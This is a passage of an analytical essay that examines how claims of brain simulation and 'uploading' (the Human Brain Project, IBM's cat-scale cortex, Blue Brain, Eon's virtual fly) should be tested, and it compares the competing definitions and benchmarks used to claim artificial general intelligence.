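| Original grant proposal | A computing infrastructure and "ultimately" emulation of the brain's computational abilities | No infrastructure. The stated aim gives no date for emulation |
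| Commission agreement, 2015 | Infrastructure, tools and mathematical models | Tools that nobody built or nobody used |
| Position paper, 2023 | Digital twins for particular purposes | A twin that did not serve its purpose |
| Final assessment, 2024 | A shared infrastructure for collecting and modelling brain data | No working infrastructure |

Destexhe would object to the top row. He argues that the press confused the Human Brain Project with Blue Brain, and that only Blue Brain set out to simulate a whole brain cell by cell. The Human Brain Project aimed to use information technology to better understand the brain and its diseases. Its plan included a detailed simulation, but he estimates that this accounted for perhaps 10% of the budget and effort. Far more went to simplified models, brain atlases, databases, robotics and *neuromorphic* computers, whose circuits imitate neurons. Much of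 that work came from older European projects that had little to do with Markram, and few people criticised it.

Most of the money was meant for work other than the detailed simulation, so it is wrong to describe the project as a billion euros spent on a failed simulation. But a project's sales pitch can differ from its budget. Destexhe himself says Markram "masterfully defended" the project before the EU's reviewers, and doubts that it could have existed without him. The board called simulation the project's unique selling point. The detailed simulation may therefore have taken a tenth of the budget but played a much larger part in winning the funding, so a funder who wants to know whether it was misled has to examine the pitch.

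### What Europe got, and what it paid

No one had simulated a whole human brain when the project ended in September 2023. But its researchers had combined detailed maps of about 200 brain regions into an atlas and discovered six regions in the prefrontal cortex. They had also mapped part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They developed personalised brain models for people with epilepsy, and a clinical trial called EPINOV recruited 356 patients to test whether such models help surgeons find where seizures start. The trial's results were not yet available when the project ended. Many of the data and tools are now available through EBRAINS, an online platform for brain research that continued after the project ended.

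Even some insiders thought the project's results did not form a coherent whole. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," Frégnac told Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. John Ngai, who directs a rival American programme, was more positive, saying he thought EBRAINS was a valuable tool and that collecting data without a grand hypothesis was defensible when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

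The sources disagree about how much of the project's funding came from the EU. The 2023 Scientific American article puts the total at €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the final evaluation for the Commission, gives the same total but describes all of it as EU funding. The difference is €201 million, a third of the total, and the evaluation gives no indication that the EU's share is in doubt.

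Both figures are far below the original plan. Slides from the Human Brain Project (2017) still gave the total as €1 billion, half for a core project and half for partnering projects. National governments and other institutions were supposed to supply a large share, but by late 2015 few had committed anything. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned of this reluctance, along with reduced EU funding and widening scientific goals. In Markram's defence, Europe never fully funded what he had promised. Full funding probably would not have been enough, though, since the project's own scientists came to doubt that anyone could build a full replica.

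### Why nobody scored the promise

The Commission appointed five outside experts to judge the project's ten years as a whole. EBRAINS, which the panel praised, summarised the result as a "strongly positive conclusion" in its *Independent expert report*. Pipa and colleagues credit the project with a new way of doing neuroscience and count more than 3,000 publications and 12 spin-off companies. They think brain simulation was probably one of its most successful activities.

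The panel assessed the project against its "specific objectives" and did not set out to decide whether a supercomputer had simulated a human brain. It named the main objective as a shared computing infrastructure that would help neuroscientists collect, analyse and model data about the brain. By that standard, the project did well, because the infrastructure, called EBRAINS, exists and people use it. Nine of the project's 15 performance indicators exceeded their targets, particularly those that counted institutions using the platform or contributing to it.

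The panel did acknowledge shortcomings. It wrote that the figures for outside users might be biased because they did not separate out people who had logged in only once. It found that use of one platform, for sharing hospital data, had "remained limited", and said that linking the microscopic level of the brain to behaviour was still at an early stage. A careful reader can infer from these remarks that nobody had built Markram's brain. But the assessment never compares the 2009 promise with the 2023 result or records that the promise failed.

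Frégnac gives several reasons why the project was hard to evaluate fully. It changed many of its objectives. The Commission often brought in new reviewers at each phase, and the successive panels shared no fixed set of questions for comparing the first year with the last. Monitoring became stricter after the mediation, and administrators even tracked the productivity of individual postdoctoral researchers and animal care technicians, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the brain simulation was on schedule.

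The final panel's membership partly addresses the complaint about continuity. All five experts had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and Frégnac himself recommends that the same experts follow a flagship from start to finish. But experts who have advised a project for years are also judging the results of their own advice. The interviews that Pipa and colleagues list were with people inside the consortium, and Commission officials assisted the panel, so the panel was close to both the project and its funder. A fixed grid would have eased this tension, because new and veteran reviewers would have had to answer the same questions.

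The assessment also came too late to influence the decision on whether to keep funding EBRAINS. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the call. It launched a successor project with the same sum in January 2024. The panel finished its manuscript that July, and the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) page gives the publication date as September 19.

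Rewriting the aims was reasonable in itself. The mediators had asked for achievable objectives, and it would have been foolish to pursue a bad plan for another eight years just for consistency. Pipa and colleagues praise the project for adapting quickly, and some of its best results, such as the personalised epilepsy models, were unforeseen. But the Commission could have added a page to the 2015 agreement, without hindering the research, stating that the project no longer expected to simulate a human brain cell by cell by 2023 and explaining why.

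The missing page matters because a reviewer who wants to know how often brain simulation projects succeed will look up the earlier cases. The official file on the biggest European one contains a strongly positive assessment, which, taken at face value, would make the next proposal to simulate a brain seem more likely to succeed. The 2009 promise should be counted as a failure, separately from the infrastructure, which was a success.

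### Two programmes that promised something else

The same jury chose the Graphene Flagship in the same contest, so the selection process cannot fully explain what went wrong. Frégnac reports that the graphene project delivered 60% to 70% of the specific applications it had promised. It performed 13 times better than expected on patents, relative to its funding and to other EU projects, and its 17 spin-off companies raised over €130 million in private money. A study projects that the flagship will have added €3.8 billion to the EU's economy between 2014 and 2030, but this figure deserves some caution because the flagship commissioned the study and part of the period is still in the future.

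The figure of 60% to 70% sounds modest, but it is more informative because the promises were specific enough to count. Graphene researchers were trying to commercialise a material that already existed, while the Human Brain Project had to fill large gaps in basic knowledge before it could build what Markram had described. The projects were also organised differently, with Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden loosely coordinating the graphene work as an open network that wasn't centred on one person's vision. Two projects are too few to show how much of the difference was due to management and how much to the subject, but I doubt that better management would have produced a simulated brain.

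When President Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, many neuroscientists feared that it too would take money from other research in pursuit of vague or unattainable goals. According to the 2015 Scientific American article, the National Institute of Mental Health, one of the agencies behind the initiative, put it on hold and named a panel of 15 leading brain experts. After a year of discussion and public workshops, the panel arrived at a programme to build better tools for monitoring, measuring and stimulating the brain. Research teams would compete for grants through ordinary peer review. The debate among neuroscientists shaped the American plan before any award, whereas in Europe it came after the award and nearly wrecked the project.

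The article gave the initiative a good chance of success, but this was a forecast made two years in, and it was based partly on the initiative's easier target. A programme that promises tools will almost certainly produce some. Peer review also tends to favour ideas that reviewers already know, so relying on it alone would protect a funder well against promises like Markram's but make it hard to recognise one that was true. Europe could have funded both kinds of project in one programme. On Destexhe's estimate, the detailed simulation needed only about a tenth of the budget, and the Commission could have announced it as a long shot while promising the public an atlas and a set of tools.

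## What would show that a simulation works like a brain?

The Human Brain Project never produced a simulated human brain, so nobody had to decide whether one worked. Other teams have announced finished simulations of animal brains, and critics have pointed out what was missing from them. Two of these disputes, over a simulated cat brain in 2009 and a simulated fruit fly brain in 2026, suggest which tests the next simulation should have to pass.

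### A cat that did not chase rats

The cat simulation that Modha's group at IBM announced in November 2009 had about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat has in its cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It ran on 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), written for IBM's partner Berkeley Lab, reports that it ran in near real time, but *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) gives the speed as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

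Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a "scam", and sent copies to reporters. He said the simulation did not even reach the level of an ant's brain, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009). He objected on technical grounds that IBM had used only "point neurons", which left out "99.999% of the brain", as summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

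Nobody can measure such a percentage, but the objection itself is easy to explain. A real neuron is shaped like a tree. It receives signals along branches called dendrites, and pores in its membrane called ion channels affect how each signal travels, so the effect of a signal depends partly on where it arrives. A point neuron has no shape. The computer stores one voltage for the whole cell, raises it when excitatory signals arrive, lowers it when inhibitory ones do, and lets it drift back towards a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. A common version is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* model:

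$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{g-(v-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

Here *v* is the voltage, *g* is the total recent input, and *T* sets how quickly the voltage responds. IBM's neurons were slightly more complex, because their firing slowed with repetition and their synapses could change in strength.

Modha never said that the program behaved like a cat. He wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain instead of a cat-scale simulation. His team also spread the work so evenly that the processors' loads differed by only 0.3%, which is difficult, and that engineering won the Gordon Bell Prize. Calling the work a "hoax" was therefore unfair to Modha, though it was a reasonable reaction to headlines about a cat's brain.

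When the team stimulated the simulation, activity spread between groups of neurons in a pattern that Modha called "remarkably similar" to those seen in experiments on real brains. This is some evidence about how activity spreads through a cortex, but it is very little evidence about cats. As Scientific American pointed out at the time, the large simulations from both IBM and Markram's group resembled sleep or epilepsy far more than a cat's behaviour, since neither had senses or any way to move.

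The number of neurons in a simulation cannot show whether it works like a brain, because a cat has the same number when it is hunting, sleeping or having a seizure. By 2012, IBM had simulated 65 billion neurons, which Modha (2012) reported ran 388 times slower than real time. The simulation had about three-quarters as many neurons as a human brain, but that did not make it equivalent to three-quarters of a human mind.

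### A patch of rat cortex

Markram's letter also raised the question of how to judge his own project, Blue Brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. He wrote that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success.

Blue Brain partly answered this question in October 2015, when it published a reconstruction of a small piece of cortex from two-week-old rats. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015) describes the model's online resource. The model had 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes and about 36 million synapses, according to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, a later study that used it. IBM's simulation was more than 30,000 times larger, but Blue Brain's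 neurons had branches and ion channels, and the team could compare them with real ones. The team adjusted the ion channels until each electrical type of neuron behaved as it did in laboratory recordings.

The wiring was harder to check because nobody had a connectome of the cortex. Instead, an algorithm predicted the connections from data such as the cells' shapes and densities. Seung had already criticised Blue Brain for assuming that synapses form by chance wherever branches touch. Neuroscientists had found exceptions to that rule.

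A much larger version, published in January 2026, models about 4.2 million neurons in a region of rat cortex that processes touch. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes its anatomy, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its physiology. Researchers simulated a piece with about 210,000 neurons and activated its incoming fibres as a flick of a whisker would. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports that the timing of firing in each layer closely matched recordings from living animals.

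This is a real test of activity, although it compares groups of neurons rather than individual cells. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that the model's neurons lacked most of their synapses, because those come from parts of the brain outside the model. The team made up for the missing input by injecting random signals into every cell. An algorithm set the strength of these signals so that the network would fire at lifelike rates and respond realistically to whisker stimuli. The match with living animals was therefore partly a result of this tuning. A response that the model had not been tuned to produce would be stronger evidence.

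Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes that mission as overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains. This is a claim about software for building models, and it is far more modest than Markram's 2009 promise of a human brain. One neuroscientist who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for eLife refers in passing to "the failed Blue Brain mega-project". "Failed" is fair if the project is judged by Markram's promise, but it did leave behind a model of a piece of cortex that other scientists can download and test.

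### How Eon built its fly

On March 8, 2026, Eon's chief executive announced the company's virtual fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling it "a real uploaded animal". Two days later, the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). The fly combines parts that other researchers had already published.

The simulated brain comes from a connectome of an adult fly. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron, and a connection's strength depends on its number of synapses. Each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depending on which chemical signal it probably releases. No neuron fires until something stimulates it, and the connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged.

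The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real one. Eon used controllers for this body that were already trained with other software to imitate walking flies.

A loop joins the two parts:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
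3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The controllers carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The third step is the weak point. A real fly has more than 1,000 *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon used a handful, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's movements without simulating its engine. The comparison is good, but it also shows how little the connectome contributed to the walking. The connectome supplied a speed and a direction, and the controllers moved the six legs. It did not guide the fly by sight either.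 Eon describes the activity in its visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", with little effect on behaviour.

If a simulated body can already walk, it is hard to tell whether the simulated brain works. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that such a body can turn noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps, so even a random signal generator might make it look like a fly. The fly's virtual world was also so simple that it may have offered only one sensible action at each moment. If the fly grooms when it is dusty and eats when it reaches food, a viewer cannot tell whether 140,000 simulated neurons or a few lines of code produced the behavior.

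### What the 91% measured

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which describes the brain model before it had a body. The lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. His team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. The predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming, and many were about which neurons respond to a taste or a touch. None concerned the virtual fly's walking or its search for food.

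Most of the 164 came from a single screen. The researchers used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be the source of the 95% accuracy that Gizmodo attributes to Eon.

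These percentages make the model look better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types caused the movement, so a rule that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. Without the screen, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%. Its positive predictions are much more impressive, because it picked 10 of the 14 types that worked and only one of the 92 that did not. A positive prediction was therefore about 66 times as likely for a type that worked as for one that did not, which makes this a very informative test by the standards of the earlier section on evidence.

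The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, would suppress feeding except when the sugar signal was very strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of this prediction. Scientists had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to salt.

As a control, Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the same overall mix. Strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons activated a key feeding neuron in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled wiring. Every shuffled network had as many neurons as the original, so this is direct evidence that matching a brain's neuron count is not enough to reproduce its function.

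The model's failures are consistent with its simplifications. It was often wrong about inhibitory neurons, because all its neurons are silent at rest, leaving nothing to suppress. It also did badly on a neuron that seems to use slower chemical signals, which the model leaves out. Even so, the 2024 paper is decent evidence that a fly's wiring explains a good deal about two of its circuits. The problem arose when Andregg applied the paper's score to a different system and used it to support a much larger claim.

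### The objections and the company's answers

The neuroscientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) mostly wanted more evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal expected code and enough technical detail for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said Eon should compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures, and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing a fly's brain, partly because the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is only partly right, because the model estimates both, although estimates based on counting synapses fall far short of measurements.

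Eon's uploaded fly combines wiring, a body and other data from different animals, so it is not a copy of any one of them.

Andregg stood by the word "uploaded" after hearing the criticism. He agreed the fly was not a perfect replica but said uploading has different levels. Shiu was more cautious, and said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". He would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The technical account also warns against treating the results as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

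Andregg's idea of levels is reasonable, but a company that uses it should say which level it has reached and what test would show this. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, but the framework would have been more useful before the announcement.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the same body in the same way. *The digital sphinx* describes a related experiment by Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group began the work in December 2025 and posted the paper's first version about two weeks after Eon's announcement. Brunton already knew Eon's work because the company had approached her and a colleague in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened. She is therefore not a complete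 outsider, but her team has released all its code, so others can check the result.

The group used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, to control a simulated fly. The fly had 148 sensors reporting the positions and movements of its legs and body. The researchers fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. A separate artificial neural network, the *decoder*, then used the activity of the worm's motor neurons to control 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

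The researchers trained only the decoder and kept the worm's connections fixed. They used *deep reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which software adjusts a network to earn a higher score. Leg movements like those of real flies earned a higher score.

The result walked very realistically, with lifelike joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The decoder had learned to turn whatever rhythms it received into steps. According to the paper, the model is scientifically meaningless and reveals nothing about either animal.

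A system with a faithful copy of a fly's brain would presumably walk like a fly, but so does a system with a worm's brain. A video of lifelike walking is therefore little evidence that a simulation works like a fly's brain, because the video would be about as likely if it didn't.

The sphinx differs from Eon's fly. Brunton's group trained a decoder specially for the worm, while Eon says it used existing controllers and set the links by hand. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, and outsiders cannot settle the point without the company's code. In both systems, though, something other than the connectome produced the gait. The experiment casts much less doubt on the 2024 brain model, which had no trained decoder and only one adjustable number, and which failed when researchers shuffled the wiring.

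eLife's editors called the study valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis. The three reviewers of *The digital sphinx* found real gaps. The authors assert that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they did not try one. The first reviewer asked them to do so, and also to shuffle the worm's connections and to substitute other simple systems. These controls matter because the worm's wiring may have helped. Two reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically, so the decoder could have used a genuine biological rhythm. The third suspected that the trick would be harder with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

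That reviewer also asked how, if the authors had put a fly's brain in their model and connected the senses properly, they would have known that the model was useless. The second reviewer suggested counting the neurons the model needs, since the sphinx used many and a biologically meaningful solution might use few. A more direct test is to replace the brain with something absurd and see whether the result gets worse.

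### A sequence of tests

The table lists six tests from easiest to hardest to pass. Each except the first has a control, a deliberately wrong version that should fail. If the control also passes, the result is not evidence of equivalence.

| Test | What has to match | Control that should fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Numbers of neurons and synapses | None, since any network of that size passes | IBM's cat-scale cortex |
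| Structure | Which neurons connect, and how strongly | The same neurons with shuffled connections | Models built on the fly connectome |
| Neural activity | Which cells fire, and when, under conditions the builders did not tune for | The same shuffled network | Parts of two fly circuits (Shiu and colleagues); partly, a patch of rat cortex |
| Behaviour | Responses to new situations, compared with real animals | A random network or a short script in place of the brain | Eon's fly, with no published control |
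| Response to lesions | What changes when particular neurons stop working | Silencing different neurons | Single neurons in the fly's feeding circuit |
| One individual's memories | Something a particular animal learned | A copy of an animal that learned something else | None |

A simulation that passes one test may still fail the next. Biologists have long had the worm's connectome, but when researchers measured how activity spreads through living worms, the wiring alone did not predict it well. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a limit on models like theirs, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that travel outside synapses.

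Behaviour comes after activity because trained software can easily imitate it, as the sphinx showed. A fair test would include tasks the controllers had never learned and compare hungry flies with fed ones, since real flies respond differently to the same food depending on whether they are hungry. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check inside the model, for instance for the internal compass that real flies use to track their heading.

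Lesions are a good test because they show whether the parts of a model do the same jobs as the parts of the brain. Shiu's team tested eleven neurons in flies. Their model predicted that losing any of six would make flies less likely to reach for water, which was right for five of them. It predicted that losing any of the other five would make no difference, which was right for four. Eleven neurons are a small sample from one circuit, but a model with the wrong wiring seems unlikely to get nine of them right.

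The largest recent machines mainly demonstrate scale. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial neurons, which its makers compared to a macaque's brain. That November, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The mouse simulation is far smaller, but it reproduces the brain's structure more closely because its builders used detailed biological data about cells and connections.

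The most promising fly work of 2026 is also at the structure stage. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's connectome as the network that controls a simulated body. If the body walks better with such a network than with one whose connections are shuffled, that is evidence that the fly's wiring is useful for walking, though the network's activity might still look nothing like a fly's. The new map of the male fly that Google Research helped produce covers the central nervous system, not just the brain. Future teams could use it to replace some of the links that Eon had to choose by hand.

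Few projects need to pass all six tests. A model that helps surgeons find where seizures start has to match a patient's brain activity and predict the effect of an operation, but it does not need the patient's memories. Calling a simulation an "upload" implies that it passes all six. For the last test, researchers could teach each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by coin toss, and then scan their brains. A separate team, which did not know the results of the tosses, would build the simulations and record which smell each one avoided. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

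## Which definition of general intelligence is being claimed?

Claims of AGI are often vaguer than a company's claim to have simulated a fly's brain, which at least names the brain to compare the simulation with. Brockman announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", but neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points this out and adds that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

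People who claim general intelligence may mean very different things by it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one that requires resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" and another that requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Most definitions use one of four criteria for success: doing tasks, replacing workers, having the full range of human mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently.

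### Doing tasks as well as people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known scale of this kind. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a Virtuoso system with narrow generality.

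The scale has no official threshold for calling a system AGI. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people have meant by the term, and it requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". That rating is too old to be much use in judging models that can finish a day's worth of software work.

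Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one. A developer who chooses the tasks can therefore largely choose the level its system is given. The scale also treats generality as all or nothing, so a system that could do a third of what people do would be hard to place. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

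### Replacing workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody has published a score for a system against this definition, because that would require comparing the system with workers across the whole economy.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) say they think this definition is potentially very useful, because a system that met it would unquestionably matter. But they call testing for it in a laboratory a "category error". Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people. The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. When machines make some kinds of work cheap, people switch to other kinds, so a system that could do most of the valuable work of 2018 might not be able to do most of the valuable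 work of 2030.

Small changes in wording can change a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert forecasts that put machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers at 2047, but the full automation of labour at 2116. Those forecasts predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the dates themselves deserve little weight. The 69-year gap is still striking because the two descriptions sound nearly the same.

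### Having the full range of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus. The definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten abilities from this theory, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

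An AI must score 100% to meet this definition. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from new experience. The newest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website is GPT-5's, so it is not yet known whether Astra meets this definition.

A simple average can hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that people with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually have real trouble functioning, and compares the scores that different averaging rules would produce. One such rule, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory would cut its total from 57% to zero. The choice of rule changes how far from AGI a system appears to be, but not which systems pass,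 since a total of 100% requires full marks in every ability under either rule.

The pass mark is harder to defend. The sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that educated people often have, not everything such people know collectively, but many well-educated adults would miss at least one of those questions. A standard named after the well-educated adult should not be one that many such adults would fail. The tests' construct validity is also a problem, because psychologists checked them on people and nobody has established that a machine's score means the same thing.

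DeepMind's newer proposal deals with the pass mark by testing people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Levels scale, lists ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Testers would give the same held-out tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the people the AI beat on each faculty. There are no scores yet, because Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate, especially for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

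The paper describes a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. The real figure would be higher because mental abilities tend to be correlated, but such a system would still have a better all-round profile than most people.

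As Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for this tendency of abilities to go together. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI models and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models across five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in people. The figure is high partly because later models were better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the single factor's share fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group had only four models, so the fall may be due to chance. If it is real, testers can infer less about a new model's other abilities from its skill at mathematics than they could in 2023.

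### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects all of these measures because they count skills a system already has, which a developer can produce with enough training data. In 2019 Chollet defined AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure this with puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid in at most two attempts. Each puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that every puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public. This shows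 that people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. It scored 54% at $31 per puzzle when another company added software that made it check and refine its answers. The software raised the score by 23 points but multiplied the cost by 38, so under a definition based on efficiency, the gain is much less impressive than the scores alone suggest.

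The third version consists of games without instructions and measures both whether a player wins and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, compares those action counts with people's. In the latest result, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. The benchmark has no pass mark, and ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

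This caution is sensible, because a system could be very good at learning puzzle games and much worse at learning to run a school. The benchmark can therefore count against a claim of AGI but can never confirm one. Chollet's team has replaced the test twice, which keeps it challenging but makes scores hard to compare over time. Keeping the puzzles secret may not keep them unfamiliar. Chollet and colleagues think models' reasoning still depends on their knowledge of the type of task, and that this has led to new forms of contamination.

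### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a developer announces that a new system is AGI, and independent testers confirm three results:

- It beats the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 varied cognitive tasks that the testers chose in advance, some of which involve learning a new skill.
- It gets full marks for nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, but only 2 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, because it forgets most of what it learned when a session ends.
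- In trials at three companies, it handles customer support and bookkeeping as well as the staff do, with a supervisor checking its work.

| Definition | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Above the median on 80% of tasks | Pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 92%, with a pass mark of 100% | Fail |
| OpenAI's charter | As good as staff in two kinds of job, under supervision | Undecided |

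Everyone could agree on all three results and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. More tests of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement. Unsupervised trials in more occupations could settle the third verdict, but the other two would still conflict.

Even the pass depends on who counts as a "skilled adult", which a press release might leave out. For a translation task, the term could mean anyone who speaks both languages or only professional translators. If testers compared the system with professionals and it beat only 45 of the 100 medians, it would no longer be "Competent".

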